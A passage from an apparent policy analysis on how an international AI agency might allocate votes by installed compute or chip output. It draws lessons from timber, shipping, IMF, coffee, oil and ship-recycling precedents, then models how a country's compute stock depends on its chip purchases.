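The two demands don't conflict as long as producers and consumers have separate votes, because each could be met within one of the two classes. If the classes were merged, every extra vote for forest would come partly from importing countries, which have very little tropical forest. ITTO's *Council moves forward on ITTA negotiation; Members announce new funding commitments* (2025) also gives the effect on votes and contributions as a reason some members preferred to keep the classes unchanged. A single class would probably make the forest share much harder to negotiate than it was in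 1983.

Some of the countries with the most at stake, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were absent. Only 14 of the 37 producers attended on the first day.

ITTO's *Decision 4(LXI)* (2025) tentatively schedules two preparatory meetings, then four negotiating rounds in Geneva between the third quarter of 2027 and the first quarter of 2029. ITTO's *62nd session of the International Tropical Timber Council* (2026) puts the first preparatory meeting on 13 and 14 November 2026 in Yokohama, straight after the council's annual session. On the last day of that session, allAfrica's *Togo* (2026) reported that the new treaty would have to cover biodiversity loss and climate change as well as forest management.

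It isn't yet clear whether the Yokohama meetings settled anything about votes. They only prepared for the talks, so the present formula stays in force for now. In Panama City, the EU had questioned whether a deal in 2029 would leave governments enough time to ratify it. The 2006 agreement came into force almost six years after its adoption. At that pace, a formula agreed in early 2029 would not allocate votes until about the end of 2034.

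## What happened when other bodies counted holdings or capacity?

Forests are easy to assign to countries because they don't move. AI chips, like ships or bags of coffee, can cross a border in a day, and a foreign company may own them. International bodies have counted several kinds of movable holdings, with mixed results.

| Case | What the rule counted | What the count decided |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime Safety Committee, from 1959 | Registered shipping (a stock) | Seats |
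| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Currency reserves (a stock), beside income and trade | A guide to quotas, which determine votes |
| Coffee agreement of 1976 | Coffee in storage (a stock), beside past exports | Export quotas |
| Oil exporters | Oil reserves and production capacity (both stocks) | Reserves were an argument over quotas, while capacity helps set them |
| Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling | Registered shipping (a stock) and ships recycled in a year (a flow) | When the treaty took effect |

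### Whose ships are they?

The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now called the International Maritime Organization, is the UN's shipping agency. Its founding treaty of 1948 created a Maritime Safety Committee with fourteen seats. At least eight had to go to "the largest ship-owning nations", but the treaty didn't define ownership.

The members first elected the committee in January 1959. They had a list of national fleets from Lloyd's Register, a private organisation that published shipping statistics. Liberia ranked third on the list and Panama eighth, but most of the ships in these two fleets belonged to foreigners who had registered them there for convenience. According to the International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), the members rejected Liberia by 14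 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9. They elected the countries ranked ninth and tenth instead. Liberia then proposed asking the Court whether this was legal, and the members agreed.

The United Kingdom argued that ships "had really to belong" to a country to count for it. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands also argued that the treaty's phrase had no precise meaning, so the members could use their own judgement. They said the members could also consider how much a country knew about safety at sea, and that Liberia and Panama had little to contribute.

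Norway proposed starting with the tonnage under a country's flag, subtracting that of foreign-owned ships, and adding that of ships the country's nationals had registered elsewhere. In its submission in the International Court of Justice's *Written Statements*, France objected that the tonnage tables were private statistics whose publishers did not guarantee them. But nobody had claimed at the election that the figures were wrong.

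Liberia and Panama replied that registered tonnage was the only test. The United States supported them and pointed out that the two countries had 15 per cent of the world's active fleet between them. On their reading, the members had to look up the eight largest fleets and had no choice to make.

The Court agreed with Liberia and Panama by nine votes to five. It reasoned that the guarantee of eight seats would mean nothing if the members could decide for themselves which countries were the largest shipowners. Earlier drafts of the treaty reserved nine of twelve seats for the largest fleets. India got that share reduced, but every draft kept the guarantee.

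The judges then had to choose between registration and ownership. They noted that IMCO already used registered tonnage for other purposes. The treaty could take effect only once seven of its parties had at least a million gross tons of shipping each, and officials had used registered tonnage to check this. Four days after denying Liberia a seat, the members had also adopted a budget formula that charged each country mainly by its registered tonnage, so Liberia had to pay for the ships on its register.

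Registration was also much easier to check. A ship's shareholders may live in several countries, and the British delegate had called their nationality "an unnecessarily complicated criterion". The Court quoted this remark when it rejected the British position.

Its last reason is the most useful for a regulator. The committee could only recommend safety rules, and the states with legal authority over the ships had to enforce them. If a Greek shipowner's tanker flew the Liberian flag, the committee needed Liberia's cooperation.

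*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana* (1960) objected that registering ships is different from owning a merchant fleet. He thought a fleet should reflect a country's economy and that there should be a "genuine link" between a ship's owner and its flag. This is a more convincing account of economic power than the majority's, but it doesn't provide a number. Norway's calculation would have provided one, but it required facts about ownership that the majority thought too hard to establish.

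The majority's rule is easy to check, but a country can exploit it to climb the list by offering shipowners low fees and light regulation. The dispute was about the attribution rule, which decides which country a ship counts for. An AI agency would need such a rule for data centres with foreign owners.

In April 1961, IMCO's members dissolved the committee, ordered a new one formed according to the Court's interpretation, and confirmed everything the old one had done (*Report on Request by the First Assembly for an Advisory Opinion*, 1961). Liberia got a seat on the new committee but Panama didn't, presumably because other countries' fleets had overtaken Panama's.

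In 1965 the members adopted an amendment, reproduced in the United Nations' *Amendment to Article 28* (1968), that enlarged the committee to sixteen and filled eight of the seats "from among the ten largest shipowning States". This allowed them to pass over any two of the ten legally, as they had done illegally in 1959.

The amendment took effect in 1968. Six years later, IMCO (1974) adopted another that opened the committee to every member, so the ranking would no longer affect who had a seat. The resolution cites growth in membership and the need for representative bodies, so the dispute over Liberia and Panama may have had little influence on the change.

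### Why do currency reserves count for so little at the IMF?

The IMF lends to countries that are struggling to pay their foreign bills. Each member has a quota, which determines how much it must be ready to contribute, how much it can borrow and most of its votes. The IMF uses a formula as a guide to these quotas:

0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves

Each term is the country's share of the world total. GDP is the value of what the country produces in a year. Openness measures its yearly payments to and receipts from other countries, and variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. Reserves are the gold and foreign currency that its authorities hold, and they are the only term that measures holdings. A final adjustment slightly narrows the gap between large and small economies.

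Before that adjustment, a country with a quarter of the world's reserves gets 1.25 percentage points of quota for them, the same as it would get for 2.5 per cent of world GDP. A country that raised its share of reserves from 5 to 10 per cent would gain only 0.25 percentage points.

The argument for counting reserves is that they indicate financial strength. The IMF lends money its members provide, and a country with large reserves can afford to provide more. Giving timber producers votes for their forests has a similar justification if the forests indicate future supply.

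Critics reply that large reserves also make a country less likely to need a loan. Some governments accumulate them by buying foreign currency to keep their own cheap, a practice the IMF has little reason to reward. Reserves also understate the strength of the United States, which needs few because other countries accept dollars.

Governments have disagreed about this for decades. An outside review group recommended a formula with only GDP and variability, which would have dropped reserves. An IMF staff paper records that the executive directors, who represent the members, did not fully agree. In July 2003, according to another IMF paper, directors broadly supported a formula with at most four variables, including reserves. The IMF's *Quota Formula Review Initial Considerations* reports that at a meeting in September 2011 there were calls to use GDP alone, or GDP and one other variable. Reserves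 still have a weight of only 5 per cent, which looks like a compromise between governments that wanted to keep them and governments that didn't.

Members report their own reserves, and no inspector checks the gold. Reserves have a small weight in the formula, so members gain little by exaggerating them, and a bigger quota also brings a bigger financial commitment. Both safeguards would be weaker if reserves made up half of the formula.

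The formula doesn't determine the votes. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that actual quota shares date from a review completed in 2010 and no longer match the formula's results. Emerging and developing economies produce about 60 per cent of world GDP but have only about 40 per cent of the votes. Updating the shares would require the consent of governments that would lose votes.

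Politics shaped the original formula too. Raymond Mikesell, the American economist who devised it in the 1940s, later recalled that his superior at the US Treasury had told him roughly what quotas it should produce. The 1983 timber formula may have had a similar origin, since it gave Indonesia, Brazil and Malaysia similar numbers of votes.

### How did the coffee agreement count stocks?

Stored coffee had a much larger role in the 1976 coffee agreement, though it affected export quotas, not votes. The quotas applied only when prices fell below a set level.

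Under the United Nations' *International Coffee Agreement, 1976* (1976), the council first set a total for the year and set aside the amounts due to small exporters. It then divided at least 70 per cent of the rest according to each country's past exports, and the remainder, normally 30 per cent, according to each country's share of the larger exporters' verified stocks. No country could have more than 40 per cent of the stock-based part unless the council changed that limit.

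Suppose the larger exporters had 50 million 60-kilogram bags to divide. They would divide 35 million according to past exports and 15 million according to stocks. A country with 20 per cent of past exports and 30 per cent of stocks would get 7 million bags plus 4.5 million, or 11.5 million. Past exports alone would have given it 10 million.

If stocks totalled 30 million bags, a country would get roughly half a bag of quota for each bag in its warehouses. It could get the same again the following year for any bag still there. The rule was probably meant to compensate countries for keeping surplus coffee off the market, but it also gave them a reason to grow more than they could sell.

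This rewarded exaggeration, so the treaty counted only verified stocks. The council had to survey each exporting country's stocks every year, at the end of that country's crop year, and the exporting countries had to cooperate. The treaty left the detailed rules for later.

A levy of two US cents on each bag exported to importing members helped pay for the checks. On 50 million bags a year, the levy would raise $1 million, which also had to cover better statistics and a system of certificates of origin.

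Checking was feasible because coffee is a physical good stored in warehouses. But crop years end at different times in different countries, so in principle someone could have smuggled coffee across a border after one count and presented it again at the next. An inspector of AI chips would have the same problem unless the counts were simultaneous or each chip had a serial number.

The stock rule had no effect at first. Frost destroyed much of Brazil's crop in 1975, and the high prices that followed kept quotas out of force until 1980.

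The negotiators based votes mainly on exports, averaged over four years, even though they were going to have a verified count of stocks. They based part of the quotas on stocks, which gave countries with large stockpiles larger quotas, and these were more valuable than votes.

Stocks could still affect votes indirectly. The country in the example could export 15 per cent more because of its stocks. If it did, its share of exports would rise from 20 to 23 per cent, and its share of the votes that depended on exports would also rise over the next few years. A formula that counts only a flow can therefore reward a stock if another rule links the two.

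### Did oil exporters inflate their reserves?

The members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) began limiting their production with quotas in 1982. Over the next few years, several of them reported large increases in their reserves, meaning the oil they expected to be able to extract. Kuwait raised its figure from about 67 billion barrels to about 93 billion in 1984. Later in the decade, Abu Dhabi raised its figure from about 31 billion to 92 billion, Iraq from 72 billion to 100 billion, and Saudi Arabia from about 170 billion to 255 billion.

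The timing is suspicious because OPEC's members were arguing over how to divide the quotas, and reserves were among the criteria they discussed. They never adopted a formula based on reserves, but a government with more oil in the ground could argue for a larger share of production. In 1998 the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère argued that the increases in reported reserves were a manoeuvre to win bigger quotas.

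No discoveries were large enough to explain the increases. Several countries also reported almost the same reserves year after year, even though they were pumping billions of barrels. In 2006 the trade newsletter Petroleum Intelligence Weekly reported that, according to internal Kuwaiti documents, the country had about 48 billion barrels of oil left, roughly half the official figure.

Part of the change has a more innocent explanation. Until the 1970s, Western companies ran most of these fields, and their estimates were often cautious. When governments took over, they had reason to reassess how much oil was recoverable. Better technology also allows companies to extract more from a field than they once expected.

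Abu Dhabi's record supports this explanation. It has produced about 40 billion barrels since it revised its figure, more than its entire old estimate, and still has plenty left, so the old figure was plainly too low. That doesn't show that 92 billion was right or explain why so many governments corrected their estimates within five years of one another.

Most likely, the old estimates were too cautious and some of the new ones too generous. Outsiders couldn't determine how generous, because the governments didn't publish data on individual fields. The possibility that reserves would count towards quotas may have been enough to change what governments reported.

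More recently, OPEC and its partners, including Russia, have turned to production capacity, the output a country could sustain. This group, known as OPEC+, sets each country's production limit relative to a baseline. A higher baseline usually lets a country sell more oil, so governments have a reason to overstate their capacity.

In 2023 the group had three consultancies, IHS, Rystad Energy and Wood Mackenzie, assess the production capacity of Angola, Nigeria and the Republic of the Congo, which had been producing less than their quotas allowed. Despite the consultancies' estimates, Angola rejected the lower target that followed and left OPEC at the end of the year.

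OPEC+ nevertheless decided to extend the approach in November 2025, when it approved a system for outside assessors to measure its members' maximum sustainable capacity during 2026. The results will be the reference for members' 2027 baselines. Capacity is easier to test than reserves because an assessor can compare it with recent production and inspect wells and pipelines. Unlike counting reserves, counting capacity also gives a country that wants a higher baseline a reason to build capacity that its quota won't let it use.

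### Why did ship recycling need two thresholds?

The Hong Kong Convention, which governments adopted in 2009, sets safety and environmental standards for recycling old ships, most of which are broken up on beaches and in yards in South Asia. It would have achieved little if only countries with large fleets had joined, because their ships could still have gone to yards outside the treaty, or if only the recycling countries had joined, because shipowners could have sent their ships elsewhere.

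The treaty therefore had three conditions for taking effect. At least 15 states had to join, and their fleets had to make up at least 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. Their maximum annual recycling volume over the previous ten years also had to equal at least 3 per cent of their fleets' combined tonnage.

The recycling condition measured a flow (annual recycling volume) against a stock (the fleets of the countries that had joined), so each additional 100 million gross tons of shipping raised the recycling volume required by 3 million tons a year. A large flag state that joined without a recycling industry therefore helped meet the tonnage condition but made the recycling condition harder to meet.

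The International Maritime Organization tracked whether the ship recycling convention had met its requirements for taking effect, which took 14 years. Bangladesh, one of the largest recycling countries, and Liberia, one of the largest flag states, joined on the same day in June 2023. The convention then had 22 member states, with about 46 per cent of world tonnage and a recycling volume equal to about 3.3 per cent of their fleets. It took effect on 26 June 2025.

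In 1959, the ships on Liberia's registry had not been enough to get it onto a committee. The same kind of registry now helped to bring a treaty into force. Registration was again a sensible measure, because the treaty relies on flag states to inspect their ships and issue certificates.

The timber formula adds a stock (forest votes) to a flow (export votes), so a country can make up for a lack of one with the other. But under the Hong Kong Convention, no amount of shipping could compensate for a shortage of recycling yards, so the shipping countries had to wait for the recycling countries. Such a rule ensures that a treaty covers both groups, but it also lets either group delay the treaty for years.

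### Which lessons apply to votes?

Only the IMF uses a stock to help determine votes, and it gives that stock a weight of 5 per cent. The IMF's formula is good evidence that governments will accept a stock in a voting formula, but with such a small weight, we can learn little from it about what happens when a stock strongly affects votes. The timber agreement is a better guide to that.

The shipping case was about seats, but its lessons also apply to votes. Any formula that counts a movable asset needs a rule for deciding which state gets credit for it, and it is safer to write that rule into the treaty than to argue about it after the first election. The Court's preference for the state that can enforce the rules makes as much sense for votes as for seats.

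The oil and coffee cases are less directly relevant, because quotas are worth far more than votes. At $70 a barrel, permission to sell another 100,000 barrels a day brings in about $2.6 billion a year. A vote in the timber council brings in no revenue and increases the contribution a producer owes. Governments have much less reason to exaggerate their holdings for votes than for quotas. That would change if an AI agency used the same count to decide how many chips a country could buy or how large a training run it could license.

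The Hong Kong Convention's conditions had to be met only once, so a state gained or lost nothing under them if its fleet later shrank or its yards closed. A voting formula, by contrast, needs new figures for as long as the organisation exists. An AI agency could still use the double threshold in its founding treaty, by requiring the first members to include both the countries with most of the installed compute and those with most of the chip output.

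## How does a country's installed compute depend on chip output?

The world's installed compute is the combined computing power of all the AI chips ever made that are still in service. A single country's installed compute depends less closely on its own chip output, because it can buy chips made elsewhere and sell chips it makes. Its stock grows through its chip purchases, meaning the computing power of the new chips it puts into service in a year, wherever they were made.

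### The equation

A country's installed compute changes each year by its purchases minus its retirements:

dS/dt = A − δS

S is installed compute, A is chip purchases per year, and δ (delta) is the retirement rate, the share of installed compute that leaves service each year. dS/dt is how fast S is changing. A country with 10 million units of compute and a retirement rate of 0.2 retires 2 million units a year, so if it buys 5 million a year, its installed compute is growing by 3 million a year.

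Chip output enters the equation through the term A. A country's purchases equal its own output plus imports minus exports, apart from chips not yet installed in a data centre. Taiwan exports nearly all of its output, so its A is small.

If purchases have grown for a long time at a steady rate *g*, the stock ends up growing at the same rate. Then dS/dt equals *g*S, and substituting this into the equation gives:

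S = A ÷ (*g* + δ)

So the stock equals 1 ÷ (*g* + δ) years of purchases at today's pace. This number is small when purchases grow fast, because past purchases were much smaller than today's, or when chips are retired fast, because many of the older ones are no longer in the stock.

The rates compound continuously, so a *g* of 0.9 multiplies purchases by about 2.5 in a year, rather than the 1.9 that compounding once a year would give.

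### How fast are purchases growing?

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports. Its *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents, meaning each chip's peak speed on one kind of arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The top of a typical estimate's range is about twice the bottom.

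In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that quarterly additions had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, which makes *g* about 0.92. In 2023 the factor was roughly six. The present rate isn't unusual over a longer period, since Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year from 2019.

These are sales figures, and chips take time to install. Sellers had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

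### How fast do chips leave service?

Few chips wear out. A widely quoted failure rate of 9 per cent a year comes from Meta, which trained an AI system on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 220 stoppages due to faulty chips or their memory. As Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out, Meta was counting interruptions, not dead chips. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells.)

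Most interruptions end with a restart. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 GPUs over 855 days in Delta, an academic supercomputer in Illinois. Resetting a chip or rebooting its machine cleared many of the errors, and the operators replaced chips whose memory repairs kept failing. Zeoli puts Delta's annual replacement rate at 0.36 per cent for the A100, an older Nvidia chip, and 0.82 per cent for the H100, although the H100 figure is based on only two chips.

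Used chips can hold up well too. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a still older model, needed only one GPU replaced in a year. Titan, a retired American supercomputer, had a worse record. About 22 per cent of the 19,319 GPUs in the data analysed by *SSH-Net* (2026) had a serious failure over nearly seven years. Even if every such failure had destroyed the chip, the loss would be only 3 or 4 per cent a year.

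Owners usually retire chips for economic reasons instead. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in mid-2023 and $2.75 in September 2026. But an A100 still earns at least $1.02 an hour, by Zeoli's figures, and costs about $0.40 to run, so switching it off would lose money. The exception is a data centre that has no spare electricity, where a newer chip could do more work with the same power.

Google shut down its last P100s for cloud customers in September 2026, about ten years after Nvidia launched the model, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. Many of these chips were younger than that, because companies keep buying a model for years after its launch.

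Accountants have to estimate how long chips will last, and investors have argued about these estimates since late 2025. The large cloud companies used to spread the cost of a server over three or four years and now use five or six, according to Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*. Assuming a longer life lowers the yearly cost and raises reported profit. In early 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half.

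Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 American housing crash, called the longer lives a common fraud and estimated that they would hide $176 billion of costs between 2026 and 2028. He thinks companies replace chips after two or three years. Nvidia replied that its customers assume lives of four to six years, according to the National Law Review.

Cooper isn't persuaded by Burry. Companies can have different replacement plans for the same machine, and a company that assumes too long a life will have to report a loss later. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early. The argument continued in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, answers that a working chip doesn't prove the accounts are right, because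 it may have lost value faster than the company assumed.

Rajgopal's point matters to shareholders, but it wouldn't affect a count of installed compute, because a chip whose price has fallen by 90% still does as many calculations as before.

With a constant retirement rate δ, a chip lasts 1 ÷ δ years on average. Burry's figure of two to three years gives a δ of about 0.4, and a life of five years gives 0.2. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a typical life of three to six years, and supercomputers usually last five to seven, according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025). A rate of 0.2 is therefore a reasonable middle estimate.

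Chips may leave a country's stock at a higher rate than they leave the world's. If an American company sells its old chips to a firm in Brazil, they leave the American stock but not the world's, and Brazil's stock grows without any purchase of new chips. The equation would need an extra term if this trade became large.

### How many years of purchases does the stock represent?

The table applies the formula to three growth rates and three average lives.

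| Growth rate of purchases (*g*) | Chips last 2.5 years (δ = 0.4) | Chips last 5 years (δ = 0.2) | Chips last 10 years (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 (current) | 0.76 years | 0.89 years | 0.98 years |
| 0.4 | 1.25 years | 1.67 years | 2 years |
| 0 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |

At the current growth rate, the world's installed compute equals nine to twelve months of purchases. The dispute over how long chips last hardly affects this figure, since assuming a lifespan four times as long adds less than three months.

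The formula fits the sales data well. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold from the start of 2022 to the end of September 2025. Sales in the last quarter were 3.9 million, or 15.6 million a year at that pace, so the total equals 1.06 years of sales. The formula predicts 1.09 years if no chips retire. If chips retire at a rate of 0.2 a year, 14.2 million remain, which equals 0.91 years of sales, and the formula predicts 0.89.

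About 70 per cent of the stock in the same figures was less than a year old, and about 94 per cent was less than two years old. Both shares are slightly too high because the data omit some older chips.

A constant retirement rate is a simplification, because it treats new chips as being as likely to retire as old ones. If every chip lasted exactly five years, the stock would be 1.08 years of purchases rather than 0.89, since very few chips would be old enough to retire. That supports Epoch AI's decision to ignore retirements in its totals. The delay in installing chips matters more. With a three-month delay, a stock of 0.89 years of purchases equals only about 0.7 years of chip output.

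### Two countries that buy the same amount

Suppose two countries buy chips at the same pace today and retire them at a rate of 0.2 a year. The newcomer's purchases have long grown at a rate of 0.9 a year, and the veteran's at 0.4, which multiplies them by about 1.5 each year.

Newcomer: S = A ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.91 years of purchases

Veteran: S = A ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) = 1.67 years of purchases

The newcomer and the veteran buy equal amounts today, but the newcomer holds only about 35% of their combined stock because the veteran was buying far more a few years ago. If a class of 1,000 votes were divided between only these two countries by installed compute, the newcomer would have 353 votes and the veteran 647.

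An agency would have to add up purchases over some period, because it couldn't measure them at a single instant. The newcomer bought 44 per cent of the two countries' total over the past year and 37 per cent over the past three years, the averaging period in the timber formula. A three-year average of purchases therefore gives the newcomer almost the same share as the stock does.

### What happens when one country stops buying?

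Now suppose the veteran stops buying chips, perhaps because of an export ban, while the newcomer's purchases keep growing at 0.9. The table shows the veteran's votes out of 1,000.

| Years after the veteran stops | Votes follow installed compute | Votes follow the past year's purchases | Votes follow a three-year average of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 647 | 556 | 628 |
| 1 | 379 | 0 | 351 |
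| 2 | 169 | 0 | 116 |
| 3 | 63 | 0 | 0 |

If only the past year's purchases count, the veteran loses all its votes within a year, although it still has more than four fifths of its compute. Under a stock measure, it loses about 90 per cent of its votes in three years, mainly because votes depend on shares and the newcomer's stock grows about fifteenfold over that period. Retirements matter less, since 55 per cent of the veteran's compute is still running.

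If the newcomer's purchases stayed at today's level instead of growing, the veteran would still have 249 votes after three years and 149 after five. If votes were based on a three-year average of purchases, the veteran would again have none after three years. The choice between a stock and an average of purchases therefore matters much more when the industry isn't growing.

### Why forests are different

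A country's log exports come from its own forests, so heavy exports can deplete its stock of timber, as they did in the Philippines.

An exported chip adds to the importer's installed compute without reducing the exporter's, because it was never in service in the exporting country. The same chip counts toward the exporter's chip output and, a few months later, toward the importer's installed compute.

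Forests also hold far more years of output. At a cautious estimate of 100 cubic metres of wood per hectare, the timber producers' 1,470 million hectares hold 147 billion cubic metres, about 450 years of tropical log production at the 2024 level. Much of this wood is unsaleable or out of reach, but even a tenth of it would last 45 years. The equivalent figure for AI chips is less than one year.

Hardly any country's forest changes much in the two years between the timber council's allocations of votes. If an AI agency also allocated votes every two years, then at current rates of growth and retirement, about nine tenths of the world's installed compute would have entered service since its last count.

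### Is the gap about place or time?

These numbers suggest that a stock measure and an output measure for compute would differ mainly in whether votes go to the countries that hold chips or to those that make them. Whether the chips were bought recently or years ago should matter less.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to November 2026, so about 62 per cent of all the compute ever sold was less than a year old. The United States has ended up with 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022. A country with that share of the total must have bought more than half of the past year's chips, even if it had also bought every older chip in the world. By this rough calculation, it would keep its majority if votes were based on recent purchases instead of holdings. Basing them on chip output instead could take away nearly all of its votes,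 if its chips came from foreign factories.

This arithmetic can affect smaller countries more. The newcomer's share of today's purchases differs from its share of the stock by 15 percentage points, which is a large difference in votes. A country that stops buying chips loses its whole share of purchases while it still has chips. These are extreme histories, but the industry normally makes chips in one country and installs them in another.

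Installed compute would depend more on earlier years' purchases if growth slowed. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that spending will keep rising quickly after 2026, when it approaches $1 trillion a year. Chips have historically delivered about 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year. If that trend continued and spending stayed flat, purchases of computing power would grow at a continuous rate of about 0.26 a year. With a δ of 0.2, the stock would eventually equal about 2.2 years of purchases. With no growth in purchases, it would equal five years of purchases, and the dispute over how long chips last would start to affect votes.

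The gap between makers and holders would remain even then. A country that exports every chip it makes has no purchases, so its installed compute is zero whatever the values of *g* and δ.

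## Who would hold the votes under each measure?

An AI chip can be designed in the United States, made in Taiwan, owned in Britain, installed in Norway and used from another country. An agency would need a rule for which country each chip counts toward before it could allocate any votes.

### Which country does a data centre count for?

Installed compute could count for the country where the chips are, where their owner is based or where their user is based. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent AI computing capacity in Narvik, Norway, from a joint venture between Nscale, a British company, and Aker, a Norwegian one. The Narvik chips would count for Norway by location, would be split between the United Kingdom and Norway by ownership, and would count for the United States by use, at least until Microsoft rents them to someone else. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft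 rents some of the compute it gets from smaller cloud companies to its own customers.

Many data centres are simpler to assign to a country. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, is in Tennessee and belongs to SpaceX. It therefore counts for the United States by location and ownership, and by use whenever SpaceX trains its own AI systems there.

Ownership of data centres is often hard to define precisely. Outside investors co-own some large data centres, and others are collateral for loans. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners without strict legal or financial criteria, which is good enough for research. But a treaty would need a rule for cases such as a data centre that is 60 per cent American-owned and 40 per cent Emirati-owned.

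Counting compute by who uses it is the least stable option, because a rental contract can end in a month, but use may be what governments care about most. Under an American rule of 16 November 2026, cloud companies have 90 days to obtain licences showing that they don't serve restricted users. The rule targets Chinese developers who rent chips abroad. Nvidia responded by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), a digest of a Financial Times story. If votes were based on use, a Malaysian data centre that rented its chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would earn votes for China.

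Invoices would be the worst basis for assigning votes. Nvidia booked $104 billion of its 2025 revenue through a subsidiary in Singapore, and most of the chips sold that way can't have ended up in a country that small.

Location is the most sensible default for an agency that regulates data centres, because the host state has legal authority over the building. The International Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to ships in 1960.

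### Which country does a chip count for?

Chip output could count toward the votes of the country with the factory that makes the processor, the country with the designer's headquarters, or several countries in proportion to the value each adds.

Nvidia designed its B200 chip in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. IT-Online reports that the suppliers of such memory are South Korean and American. Micron, the American supplier, makes most of its memory in Asia, so the memory could also be attributed to more than one country.

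Nvidia's B200 chip counts as Taiwanese if chips are assigned to the country that fabricates them, and as American if they are assigned to the designer's country. It is also mostly American by value added, because Nvidia keeps roughly 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the chip's price at about $37,000, so about $28,000 counts for the United States. If memory accounts for half of the remaining $9,000, Taiwan gets credit for about $4,500, or 12 per cent of the price.

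Value added is the fairest of these rules in principle, but it depends on prices, and some chips, such as the Trainium chips Amazon designs for its own data centres, have no real market price. Epoch AI values a Trainium2 at $4,000, or about $5,900 per H100-equivalent, compared with $14,600 for Nvidia's B200. Under a value rule, a unit of Amazon's computing power would therefore earn less than half as many votes as a unit of Nvidia's, mainly because Nvidia's price includes a profit margin that Amazon doesn't charge itself.

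The gap between headquarters and factories extends beyond chips. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centres, and record which countries take part in each. Swiss companies supply nine of these elements, but only one of them comes from Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies supply one, while factories and other operations in Vietnam supply four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's nationality nor the location of its operations proves that a government controls the activity. That weakens both rules, since votes are weighted to bring in the governments whose cooperation the agency needs.

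### Who has the installed compute?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which work unusually well here because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory.

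The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, puts it at 78 per cent for chips added in the first half of 2026. The totals since 2022 include chips that are no longer in service, but this makes little difference while most of the stock is less than a year old.

China's share is the least certain, because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. That is about 10 per cent of the 20 million shipped worldwide, in line with the customs figure. China's share would be 8 per cent under the low estimate of smuggling and 15 per cent under the high one.

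A more recent figure points towards the upper half of that range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel, Sherman et al., 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. A data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips alone. If the 1.5 gigawatts is for whole data centres, it would run about 1.1 million H100s, or enough B200s to match 1.6 million H100s. If it is for the chips alone, the numbers double. But some of these chips may have arrived in 2026, when the world total was much larger.

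Researchers also have less data on China's legal compute. A note from the US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in an Epoch AI dataset as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

China's share also depends on the unit. It is 18 per cent if every chip counts equally. Many of China's chips are weak, so counting chips instead of computing power would give it 80 more votes out of 1,000. By electrical power, its share is about 11 per cent, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses ownership data.

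Counting data centres one by one covers much less of the total. Epoch AI's list of more than 60 giant sites, some still under construction, represents only about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Three of the top 60 are in China. An earlier count of this kind, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Epoch AI used that dataset to put the United States' share at about three quarters in May 2025 and China's at 15 per cent. The American share barely changes between methods, which is some reason to trust it.

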